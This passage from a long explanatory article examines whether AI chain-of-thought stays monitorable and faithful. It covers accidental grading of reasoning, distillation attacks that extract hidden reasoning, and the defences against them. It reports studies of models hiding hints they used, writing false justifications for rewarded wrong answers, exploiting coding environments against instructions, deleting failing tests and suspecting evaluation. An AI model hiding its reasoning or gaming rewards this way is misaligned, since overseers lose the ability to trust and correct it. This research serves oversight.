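In the review's example, the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only for that. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stays the same, and the monitorability score would not change. The review gives these attempts as 1.5 in 10,000 of the total, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000, so the pressure is ten times weaker than the reviewer supposed. It still might not be negligible. If the full training run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses it might have, these attempts would contain about 150 million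 of them.

It is unknown whether that is enough to change the text. In OpenAI's experiments, deliberate pressure did not change several properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds. All but one of those experiments used more affected samples than any released model had. But Redwood suspects that some properties change faster than others, and that rare remarks about a model's own aims may be among the faster ones. It estimated the chance that the accident had suppressed such remarks at about 3%.

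Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out, but researchers would lose early evidence that a model has aims its developer did not intend. Redwood also made clear that its judgement depends heavily on trust in OpenAI. A reader who suspected the company of choosing its evidence selectively would not find the published account convincing.

### Repeated accidents at Anthropic

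A month earlier, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had disclosed a larger exposure. A technical error had given the system that computes rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error was confined to office work, a small set of technical problems, and tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen.

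An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6 to the reward system, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

Redwood argued that the 8% error would have been easy to catch if someone who knew what to look for had read 100 random samples of what the reward system received. The chance that none of the 100 would contain the error is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would catch the smaller error, at 0.01%, at most about once in a hundred tries. For errors that rare, Redwood suggested an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an attempt and checks whether the reward changes too.

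Exposing the reasoning to a reward system does not necessarily harm it, because the reasoning may have little effect on the rewards. Redwood complained that the errors gave everyone less reason to trust these models' reasoning, and that such mistakes would be unacceptable at a company whose safety case depended on that text. Anthropic's safety case did not depend on it much at the time. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its own models' reasoning free of this pressure, and OpenAI's disclosure followed within weeks.

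Neither company showed users the raw reasoning of the released models involved. The errors were in the software that passes text to the reward system, which works the same way whatever users see. Hiding reasoning removes one motive for training it, but a developer also has to check what its graders receive.

### Training only the answer

Training can change a model's reasoning even if no grader sees it. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes the answers more polite or cautious may also affect the reasoning. Baker and colleagues listed this as a risk in 2025. Redwood later wrote, in its review of OpenAI's accident, that researchers had observed this effect and that it might well matter more for monitorability than the small amount of accidental grading.

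Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that training on answers has already affected Claude's reasoning. In an appendix to Redwood's post on Anthropic, he estimates that Claude models write out noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, though not mainly to the accidental exposures. He argues that Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers, and sometimes reasons in the answer itself, so whatever Anthropic rewards in the answers carries over to the reasoning. He presents this as a guess. He also expects the effect to be mainly on reasoning the model doesn't need, and that it would still write out the steps when a task is too hard to do without them.

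Other parts of ordinary training can also make a model's reasoning match its behaviour less closely. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment, asked them not to exploit those weaknesses, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit them anyway. One run used a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from how it wrote before. The reasoning stopped matching what the model did in that run, but continued to match in a run without the penalty. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to its old wording while the reward changed the behaviour. But with only two runs to compare, the difference could be due to chance.

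Developers may also penalise long reasoning to save money, which Baker and colleagues think could lead a model to do more of its work without writing it down. Even using a monitor to improve training slightly encourages a model to leave things out of its reasoning. If engineers fix only the loopholes that the monitor finds there, the remaining shortcuts are the ones the model doesn't write about. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this effect in their own training runs.

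These pressures can all exist even if no one outside the company reads the reasoning. Redwood therefore warned activists and AI company staff against focusing too heavily on keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning, since it could become uninformative even if graders never saw it.

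## The case for hiding the reasoning so that others cannot copy the model

A developer that never trains its model's reasoning still has a motive to hide it, because another company could train a competing model on the text. Researchers call this distillation, in which a "student" model learns from text that a "teacher" model supplies.

Developers commonly use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Washington security think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. The dispute is over adversarial distillation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another.

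### How a student learns from a teacher's reasoning

The copier first sends the teacher a large set of questions and saves each one with the teacher's reasoning and answer. It needs only this text, not the teacher's weights. CNAS points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask.

The copier then fine-tunes the student, which means giving further training to a model that can already write. The student receives a question and the first part of the teacher's text and predicts the next token. Training adjusts the student so that the teacher's actual token becomes more probable. For a question q and a teacher's text made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, training reduces this sum:

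Loss = −Σ log P(tᵢ | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), over every token i from 1 to n.

Every token adds a term to the student's loss, so the student can learn more from a long text than from a short one. In the earlier example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the answer, "21", is only a token or two. The student can reduce its loss by memorising it, but that doesn't help with other pairs of numbers. The reasoning contains three divisions, each of which uses the remainder from the one before, and a student that learns to write them has begun to learn a method. On hard problems, the reasoning also contains checks and abandoned approaches that a polished answer leaves out.

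Answers still have some value to a copier. If someone asks for a proof, for instance, the answer has to contain the steps.

After fine-tuning, the copier continues with reinforcement learning, which works only if the student sometimes succeeds by itself. If the student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With eight attempts, a student that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of earning any reward. If imitating the teacher raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to about a third.

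*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested distillation followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case when students had a single attempt, but distillation did more to increase the number of problems a student could solve in many attempts. Students trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning were the most accurate. The researchers conclude that a capable copier would use both, as many developers already do with text from their own models.

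### The safety argument

In 2024, OpenAI named competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of taking reasoning from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers rebutted the charge, but similar accusations resurfaced in 2026.

The most detailed accusation came in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: DeepSeek (over 150,000), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and MiniMax (13 million). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily send, so limits on individual accounts would not have stopped the copying. Anthropic identified the campaigns from repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts.

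Reasoning was only one of the copiers' targets. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek sought reasoning text for training and Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax, which had by far the most traffic, targeted coding and tool use. A copier can learn much of this from the model's answers and actions, which customers need to see.

Anthropic's main argument was about safety. It trains Claude to refuse help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it runs other protections around the model. A copier that collects Claude's answers about programming gains programming ability without those protections. If it then publishes the student model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the largest developers, makes the same argument more cautiously in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It says a malicious copier could reproduce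 a model's abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

The risk depends on whether the company that copies a model adds its own safeguards, which distillation does not prevent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) claims that companies have released distilled models without protections that match the models' abilities. As an example, it cites the Chinese company Zhipu, which it says distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

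*Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, also puts safety first, opening with a section on why distillation is a safety issue. O'Shei describes the experiment behind OpenAI's case for hiding the reasoning. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some a teacher's exact reasoning and others only high-level summaries. After fine-tuning and a light round of reinforcement learning, the students given the exact reasoning did better.

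This evidence is relevant because skill in defensive security carries over to attack. It supports hiding the exact text so that copiers have to train on summaries instead. But O'Shei does not report the size of the difference, and a small one would be a weak reason to withhold the text from every customer.

### What the falls in extraction measure

Both companies report large improvements in their defences. According to O'Shei, attempts in OpenAI's own tests to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. According to DoNews' machine-generated news brief *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and the tests used six attacking models.

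Anthropic estimated in October that its new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, though it called the evidence early. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens that distillers extract.

OpenAI's rates depend on which attacks it tried, and real copiers will look for others. Anthropic's estimate comes from actual use, but it depends on the company recognising which customers are distillers. If some distillers learned to look like ordinary customers, Anthropic's estimate of how much distillers collect would fall by more than the amount they actually collect.

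Copiers may also have switched to other companies' models. In October, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out with stronger defences, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported growing demand for GPT-6 Astra from Chinese companies hoping to extract its abilities. Tighter protection at one company may therefore do little to reduce copying overall. The safety argument also depends on how good the resulting copies are, which none of these figures measures.

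### Rebuilding the reasoning from summaries

Javaheri and colleagues measured the student models themselves. They reasoned that a copier needs text that leads a student through a similar solution, not the teacher's exact words. A summary plus an answer may contain enough hints for a much weaker model to write that text.

They first tested this with an open-weight teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (weights), because they could read all of its reasoning. Another model summarised that reasoning without the full mathematical derivations, and a small model then used the summaries and answers to write an approximation of the original reasoning. They trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the original reasoning and another on the approximation.

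After fine-tuning, the student trained on the rebuilt reasoning did worse than the other student. After reinforcement learning, the gap between them on two sets of hard mathematics problems had essentially disappeared, and both did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. A developer that measured only after fine-tuning would have concluded that its summaries were a good defence.

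Javaheri and colleagues then repeated the test with three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using only the summaries and answers that any customer can get. For Claude and GPT, they also compared the results with students trained on the actual hidden reasoning, which they had obtained through a weakness they reported to the companies. The two groups of students again performed about equally well after reinforcement learning. The researchers could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already fixed the weakness.

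OpenAI's result and this one could both be right, although they seem to conflict. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and O'Shei does not mention any attempt to expand the summaries before training. The subjects also differed, and a summary may preserve the key idea of a mathematical solution but omit dozens of small decisions that matter in a long security task. Training students on rebuilt reasoning for security tasks, then giving them a full course of reinforcement learning, would show which of these differences is responsible.

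The Oxford-led study used student models with at most 3 billion parameters and only mathematical problems, and the researchers avoided each developer's most capable models. It is still the best public test of summaries as a defence, because its training method is one that a serious copier would probably use.

If the result holds for larger models, hiding the raw text but returning summaries makes little sense as protection against copying. Honest users lose the details they need to find a mistake, while a copier only has to add a cheap step before the reinforcement learning it would have done anyway. Removing the summaries as well would make rebuilding harder, but a good answer to a hard question often explains the solution, and a student model can learn from that explanation. Removing explanations from answers would也 hurt legitimate users as much as copiers, since a mathematician, for example,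 needs the steps of a proof.

Javaheri and colleagues want developers to look for patterns across many requests, because a single request may not look suspicious. This is difficult in real time when a copier spreads its requests across thousands of accounts. They also see value in protections for particular subjects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines to answer some cybersecurity questions, which reportedly defeated one rival's attempt to collect training data on the subject.

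### Showing text that is hard to learn from

Researchers have also tried to let users read the full reasoning while making it less useful for training a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposed changing how the teacher model chooses tokens, to favour those that are still plausible under the teacher but that a stand-in student would learn little from. In the original tests, students trained on this text did much worse than students trained on ordinary text from an equally accurate teacher.

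Javaheri and colleagues found that this protection also faded. They applied the method at strengths that cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, students nearly caught up after reinforcement learning. At the highest strength they did not, but the teacher was then too weak to be useful.

Protecting a model against copying can also make its reasoning harder to interpret. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that a protected model can keep giving correct answers while its intermediate steps get worse, and proposes a method meant to keep the text fluent. But even fluent text would be partly shaped by the effort to prevent copying, so a programmer trying to find out where an agent went wrong might not know whether an odd step came from the model or from the protection.

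### What the defences cost honest customers

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the new rule that affects programmers most directly. When a customer's software sends back Claude's encrypted reasoning, Anthropic now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before it are the same as when Claude wrote it. Anthropic added the check because distillation campaigns commonly alter earlier parts of a conversation. The rule covers every programming account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts.

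Honest programmers also alter conversations. An agent that works for hours may accumulate more text than the model can handle, so its software replaces the oldest messages with a short summary. Under the new rule, the next request to Fable 5.2 then fails. The programmer can instead let the server drop the affected reasoning so that the task continues. But the model then loses its record of why it took its earlier steps, and Anthropic warns that it may produce significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 had a similar effect.

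Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits, including a tool that shortens old conversations on its own servers. Several of these replacements are still in beta. Its finished products, such as Claude Code, handle the change automatically. A related rule stops one account from reading another's reasoning, which also protects private information. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's interface now drops later reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and that its software checks for leaked reasoning in the text a model sends to outside tools.

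Filters can also block legitimate requests by mistake. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's filters, but notes that Anthropic can charge for a legitimate request it has blocked. If that rate applies to each request, a business that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 blocked.

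In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for a hidden defence against distillation. According to Clubic's *Anthropic s'excuse* (2026), a mechanism in Claude Fable 5 had lowered the quality of answers that appeared to be meant for distillation. A customer caught by mistake would have received a worse answer with no way to know why, whereas a visible error would at least have shown that something had happened. Anthropic promised to be more open about its restrictions.

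### Safety or commerce

Developers' statements contain both motives. In February Anthropic wrote about bioweapons and mass surveillance, but also about preserving America's lead in AI and about rivals acquiring abilities at "a fraction of the cost". Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged the Chinese companies to be in breach of contract for training competing models. The ban on training competing models applies regardless of how safe those models are.

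Critics find the complaint selective. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that distillation is an industry standard and that using closed models for it has long been a grey area. Ai2's own models learn partly from closed ones, and it emerged during Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert also suggests that Google probably hid Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation.

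*distilling the arguments down* compares the AI companies' complaint about copying with that of authors whose books the companies used without permission to build competing products. When OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models in early 2025, this parallel caused such a backlash that the companies quickly stopped complaining in public. The backlash also gave them a reason to emphasize safety the next time, so the change of emphasis is weak evidence of what they care about, though the safety argument may still be right.

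Most anti-copying measures serve both purposes at once. Anthropic applies its strictest version of the preserved thinking rule to some of its most capable models, which are the most dangerous to copy and also the most valuable. Evidence about the motive has to come from cases where safety and commerce would lead to different decisions:

| Decision | What safety would favour | What commerce would favour |
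|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on harmless subjects | Showing it, unless tests find that it improves dangerous skills | Hiding it whatever the tests find |
| Auditors and safety researchers who agree not to train on the text | Access on request, with checks on who they are | Little access, or access as a paid extra |
| Older models | Showing their reasoning once free models are equally capable | Hiding it while the models still earn money |
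| A competitor with strong safeguards that asks to distil | Permission, with conditions | Refusal |

Developers' behavior so far fits a commercial motive somewhat better than a safety one. They hide reasoning about harmless topics, such as recipes, as well as dangerous ones, such as viruses. Anthropic encrypted only the dangerous passages of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, but gave up that narrower policy within three months. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss with readable reasoning is only weak evidence against a commercial motive, since it was already giving those models away.

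Developers could defend hiding all of a model's reasoning on safety grounds if general skill at reasoning carries over to dangerous work. To test that, they could train some student models on a frontier model's reasoning about harmless subjects only and others on summaries, then compare how much each group improves at cyberattacks or dangerous biology. A much larger improvement in the first group would justify hiding all of the text. If the first group improved little or no more than the second, safety would justify hiding only the reasoning on dangerous subjects, and developers' reason for hiding the rest would be mainly commercial. OpenAI's comparison can't answer this question because its student models trained on coding and security from the start.

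## How far the text reports what the model computed

The arguments for showing the reasoning, and for keeping it candid, both assume that the text has something to do with how the model reached its answer. That assumption contains three claims:

- The text is causal: it helps to produce the answer, so changing the text would change the answer.
- The text is faithful: it names the factors that in fact led to the answer.
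- The text is monitorable: a reader can tell from it what the model is doing or will do.

A chain of thought can be causal without being faithful. In an invented example, a user asks how much paint a room needs and mentions that a neighbour thinks five litres. The model writes that the walls cover 40 square metres and a litre covers 10, then adds a quarter for waste and answers five litres. Without the neighbour's remark, the same model leaves out the waste and answers four. The text is causal because the model answers six if someone changes the allowance in it to a half. It isn't faithful, because the model added the allowance on account of the neighbour's figure, which the text never mentions. A reader can check the arithmetic but can't tell from the text that the model would have answered six litres if the neighbour had said six.

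A coding agent might write "I'll delete this test because it fails" when its internal activity has already made the deletion nearly certain. The agent would still delete the test if the sentence were erased, so the sentence doesn't cause the deletion. It still gives the true reason, and anyone who reads it can learn what the agent is about to do.

The text can also leave out part of the computation without misleading the reader. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 while writing out a long multiplication. A reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow all of the text.

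### The hint test

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers plant one. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A).
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

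Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses the simplest score:

F = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

Some switches happen by chance because the software picks tokens partly at random, and in those cases the reasoning has no influence to report. Anthropic corrected for this when it ran the test in 2025. According to Redwood Research's *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, the correction assumes chance switches are spread evenly across the options.

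That assumption leads to a formula. Take questions with n options where the model's original answer was not the hinted one. Let p be the share of answers that move to the hinted option, and q the share that move to any other new option. There are n − 2 of those other options, so luck sends about q / (n − 2) of the answers to each, and should send the same share to the hinted option. The fraction of hinted switches that the hint caused is therefore

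α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

and the corrected score is F / α, capped at 100%.

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. After a hint is added, 240 answers switch to the hinted option and 80 switch to one of the two options that are neither hinted nor the original answer. Chance accounts for those 80 switches, about 40 per option, so it probably accounts for about 40 of the 240 as well, which leaves 200 caused by the hint. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 60 cases, the raw score is 60/240, or 25%, and the corrected score is 60/200, or 30%.

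The assumption fails when the hint is right. A correct hint can cause a switch only on a question the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try. When Redwood asked these questions again without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. These chance switches all land on the hinted option, so the formula treats the reasoning as unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect, a problem that doesn't arise with wrong hints.

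### What the hint tests found

In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time, averaged across the kinds of hint. When the hint told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

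Anthropic then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting a model that relied more on its reasoning to disclose more in it. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. Many wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

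These results are for models from early 2025. Anthropic noted that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that on a harder task a model might have to write down what it relies on.

In January 2026 a much larger study seemed to confirm that models often fail to mention hints they were given. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, which acknowledged hints in only 20.7% of trials under ordinary instructions. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time, which he took as evidence that they had left it out deliberately.

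The 20.7% counts every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's 25%. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag in the question marked a wrong option as verified. The model answered correctly without mentioning the tag. Mehta's figure counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, even though the hint had not influenced the answer. A more useful count, drawn from his tables, is how often models followed a hint without mentioning it. They did so in 382 of 3,819 trials, or 10%, excluding the trials in which he told them to report hints.

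The claim of deliberate omission is also weak. "Did you notice any hints?" is a leading question, as Mehta acknowledges. When he told models in advance to look for hints, they reported finding one in 68.2% of questions that contained none.

Young also did a rougher keyword count and found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. A user who sees only the answer therefore misses most of these mentions.

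Young tested 12 open-weight models and scored only the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Individual models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, with no strong relation to model size. They acknowledged hints about rule-breaking more often than social hints. Across all models, the rate was 79.4% for hints from a supposedly unauthorised source, but only 35.5% for hints claiming that the model had given the same answer before.

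DeepSeek's R1 appears in all three studies, so it shows how much the method matters:

| Study | Cases counted | How the study detected a mention | R1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Hint changed the answer, corrected for chance | A language model as judge | 39% |
| Mehta, 2026 | Every trial with a hint, ordinary instructions | Keywords in the response | 32.3% |
| Young, 2026 | Hint changed the answer | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
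| Young, 2026, same cases | Hint changed the answer | Keywords, then three judge models | 94.8% |

Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which probably explains part of the gap. Redwood used Anthropic's wording but couldn't reproduce its figures for R1. R1 scored far higher for faithfulness than Anthropic had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the transcripts, but close to the published figure when the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same ones.

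The judges disagree because influence is hard to define. In one of Redwood's cases, R1 worked through a contract law question and reached the right answer, (B). It also wrote that the question's metadata gave (B) and that it should align with the metadata. Claude 3 Opus judged that R1 had relied on the metadata and disclosed doing so. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that R1 would have reached (B) through its legal argument anyway.

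Redwood's rerun covered 30 models, including some from 2026. A human researcher designed the experiments, an automated system ran them, and the researcher was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. Anthropic had written in several reports that its newer models hardly followed hints any more, which would have made the test useless. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* found that every model still followed some hints. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. But Redwood could see only summaries of these models' reasoning, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the models stopped mentioning hints or the summariser dropped the mentions.

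How much a reader can conclude when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a factor depends on how often the reasoning discloses factors that matter. Suppose, for illustration, that an improper factor decides 10% of answers, and the reasoning never mentions it in the other 90%. If the reasoning mentions the factor in 25% of the cases where it matters, an omission lowers the probability that it mattered from 10% to 7.7%. If the disclosure rate is 75%, an omission lowers that probability to 2.7%. At either rate, a mention is strong evidence that the factor mattered.

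In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to the name of the test. They argue that a model's computation spreads over many parallel operations and that any account of it in sentences has to leave things out, so omitting a hint shows that the account is incomplete, not that it is false. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The objection is fair for a mathematics problem, where a missing detail may not matter. It is weaker when the reader needed the missing detail, such as an applicant's religion in a lending decision.

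### Looking inside the model

Hint tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to follow the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which predates the company's reasoning models. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and traced how some features lead to others between the question and the answer.

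On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched its internal activity, which included features for the square root of 64. On a problem that required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When the user supplied a wrong answer to a hard problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. A solution written this way can look as if each step helped to find the answer.

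A model can misdescribe its own method even when nobody has misled it. Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

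Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation. It could have missed the cosine calculation, so finding no trace of that calculation is weaker evidence than finding the square-root step.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that turns a model's activations into text a person can read directly. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it handles each token. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words. Another copy receives only the description and learns to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers closely match the originals, so a description has to carry information about the activation to score well.

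In one safety test reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude could delete important files while writing code. The method's descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never wrote this in its reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, the descriptions indicated awareness of being evaluated on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations makes it unlikely that the method produces descriptions of suspicion regardless of what it is applied to.

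The descriptions can still be false. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. A reader can catch that kind of invention by checking the conversation, but an invented motive is much harder to catch. Training also rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the numbers, whether or not every sentence is true. So Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. Generating hundreds of tokens for each activation also takes too much compute for routine monitoring.

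Even an accurate description would not show that the suspicion changed what Claude did. To test this, researchers would have to remove the suspicion and see whether Claude behaved differently.

### Cutting, swapping and corrupting steps

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* reported early experiments of this kind in 2023, in which researchers added mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrased it. The answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and little in others.

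Task difficulty appears to explain much of that variation. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved correctly. They altered one step in its solution (changing a 2 to a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could use the right figures without mentioning the mistake, point out the mistake, or follow it to a wrong answer.

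| Task | Accuracy without interference | Followed the planted error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu had used different kinds of error on different tasks, so they checked whether this could explain the trend. When they altered only numbers, errors carried through 16 times as often in hard multi-step arithmetic as in school mathematics.

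The model may still need written steps in school mathematics, since it wrote new ones after the damaged step and those may have been essential. A model that checks its own work will also recover from planted errors, which makes its text look unused even though the model is using it. A small model trained on R1's reasoning carried fewer errors through than the other two models in the study. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recovery from explicit correction, but the result depended on how they instructed the judge. Across four versions of the instructions, the share counted as silent ranged from 4% to 89.2%.

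Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, score each step separately. They change the numbers in a step slightly, cut the reasoning off there, and measure how far the model's confidence in its usual answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two changes:

Score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

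In an invented example, altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 98% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are not. The score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.30), or 0.155. The step has little effect when the earlier steps are sound, but it can help the model reach the right answer when they contain errors.

Many steps score close to zero on both counts. On a standard set of mathematics problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, and nearly 60% of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. In some of these steps, the model appeared to be checking its work. Zhao and colleagues tried deleting steps in one model. Its accuracy was mostly unchanged when they deleted the lowest-scoring half, but collapsed quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

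Swapping experiments also indicate that some steps contribute little to the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) took steps that a separate test had marked as unnecessary and replaced each with text of the same length from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, a change indistinguishable from zero. The same swap elsewhere in the reasoning lowered accuracy by about 2 points. This real but small loss suggests that long reasoning contains enough repetition that losing almost any single step does little harm.

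*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) identifies a fault in many studies of this type. Reasoning in standard tests often ends with a line such as "The answer is X", and the open models it tested, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, tended to copy that line regardless of the steps above it. If researchers corrupt the steps but leave the last line alone, they may conclude that the steps never mattered, even though the model had used them earlier to work out that line. Jia and Mu avoid this by cutting the text after the damaged step. However, one of their alterations confidently asserts a wrong answer, which a model might also copy.

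These results suggest that in the earlier divisor problem, a model that could work out the remainder of 147 without writing it down might well ignore an error in that written step, while a weaker model probably couldn't. The stronger a model is, the harder the problem must be before the model's answer is certain to depend on the written steps.

### The view that the text is not a record of thought

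In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should stop "anthropomorphizing" the chain of thought. They would call it "intermediate tokens" rather than reasoning. When R1 writes "aha", they argue, nothing resembling a person's sudden insight has happened inside the model, and the only difference at the next token is that the input now contains the word "aha". They accept that writing such text makes models more accurate, but they object to treating it as an explanation that a user can rely on.

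Their best evidence comes from models they trained on mazes solved by A*, a search algorithm that keeps strict lists of which squares to try next. Each training example contained the maze, the record of the search and the final path. The trained models then wrote their own search record before each path. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check whether each record was valid. The validity of the record was only loosely related to the correctness of the path, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

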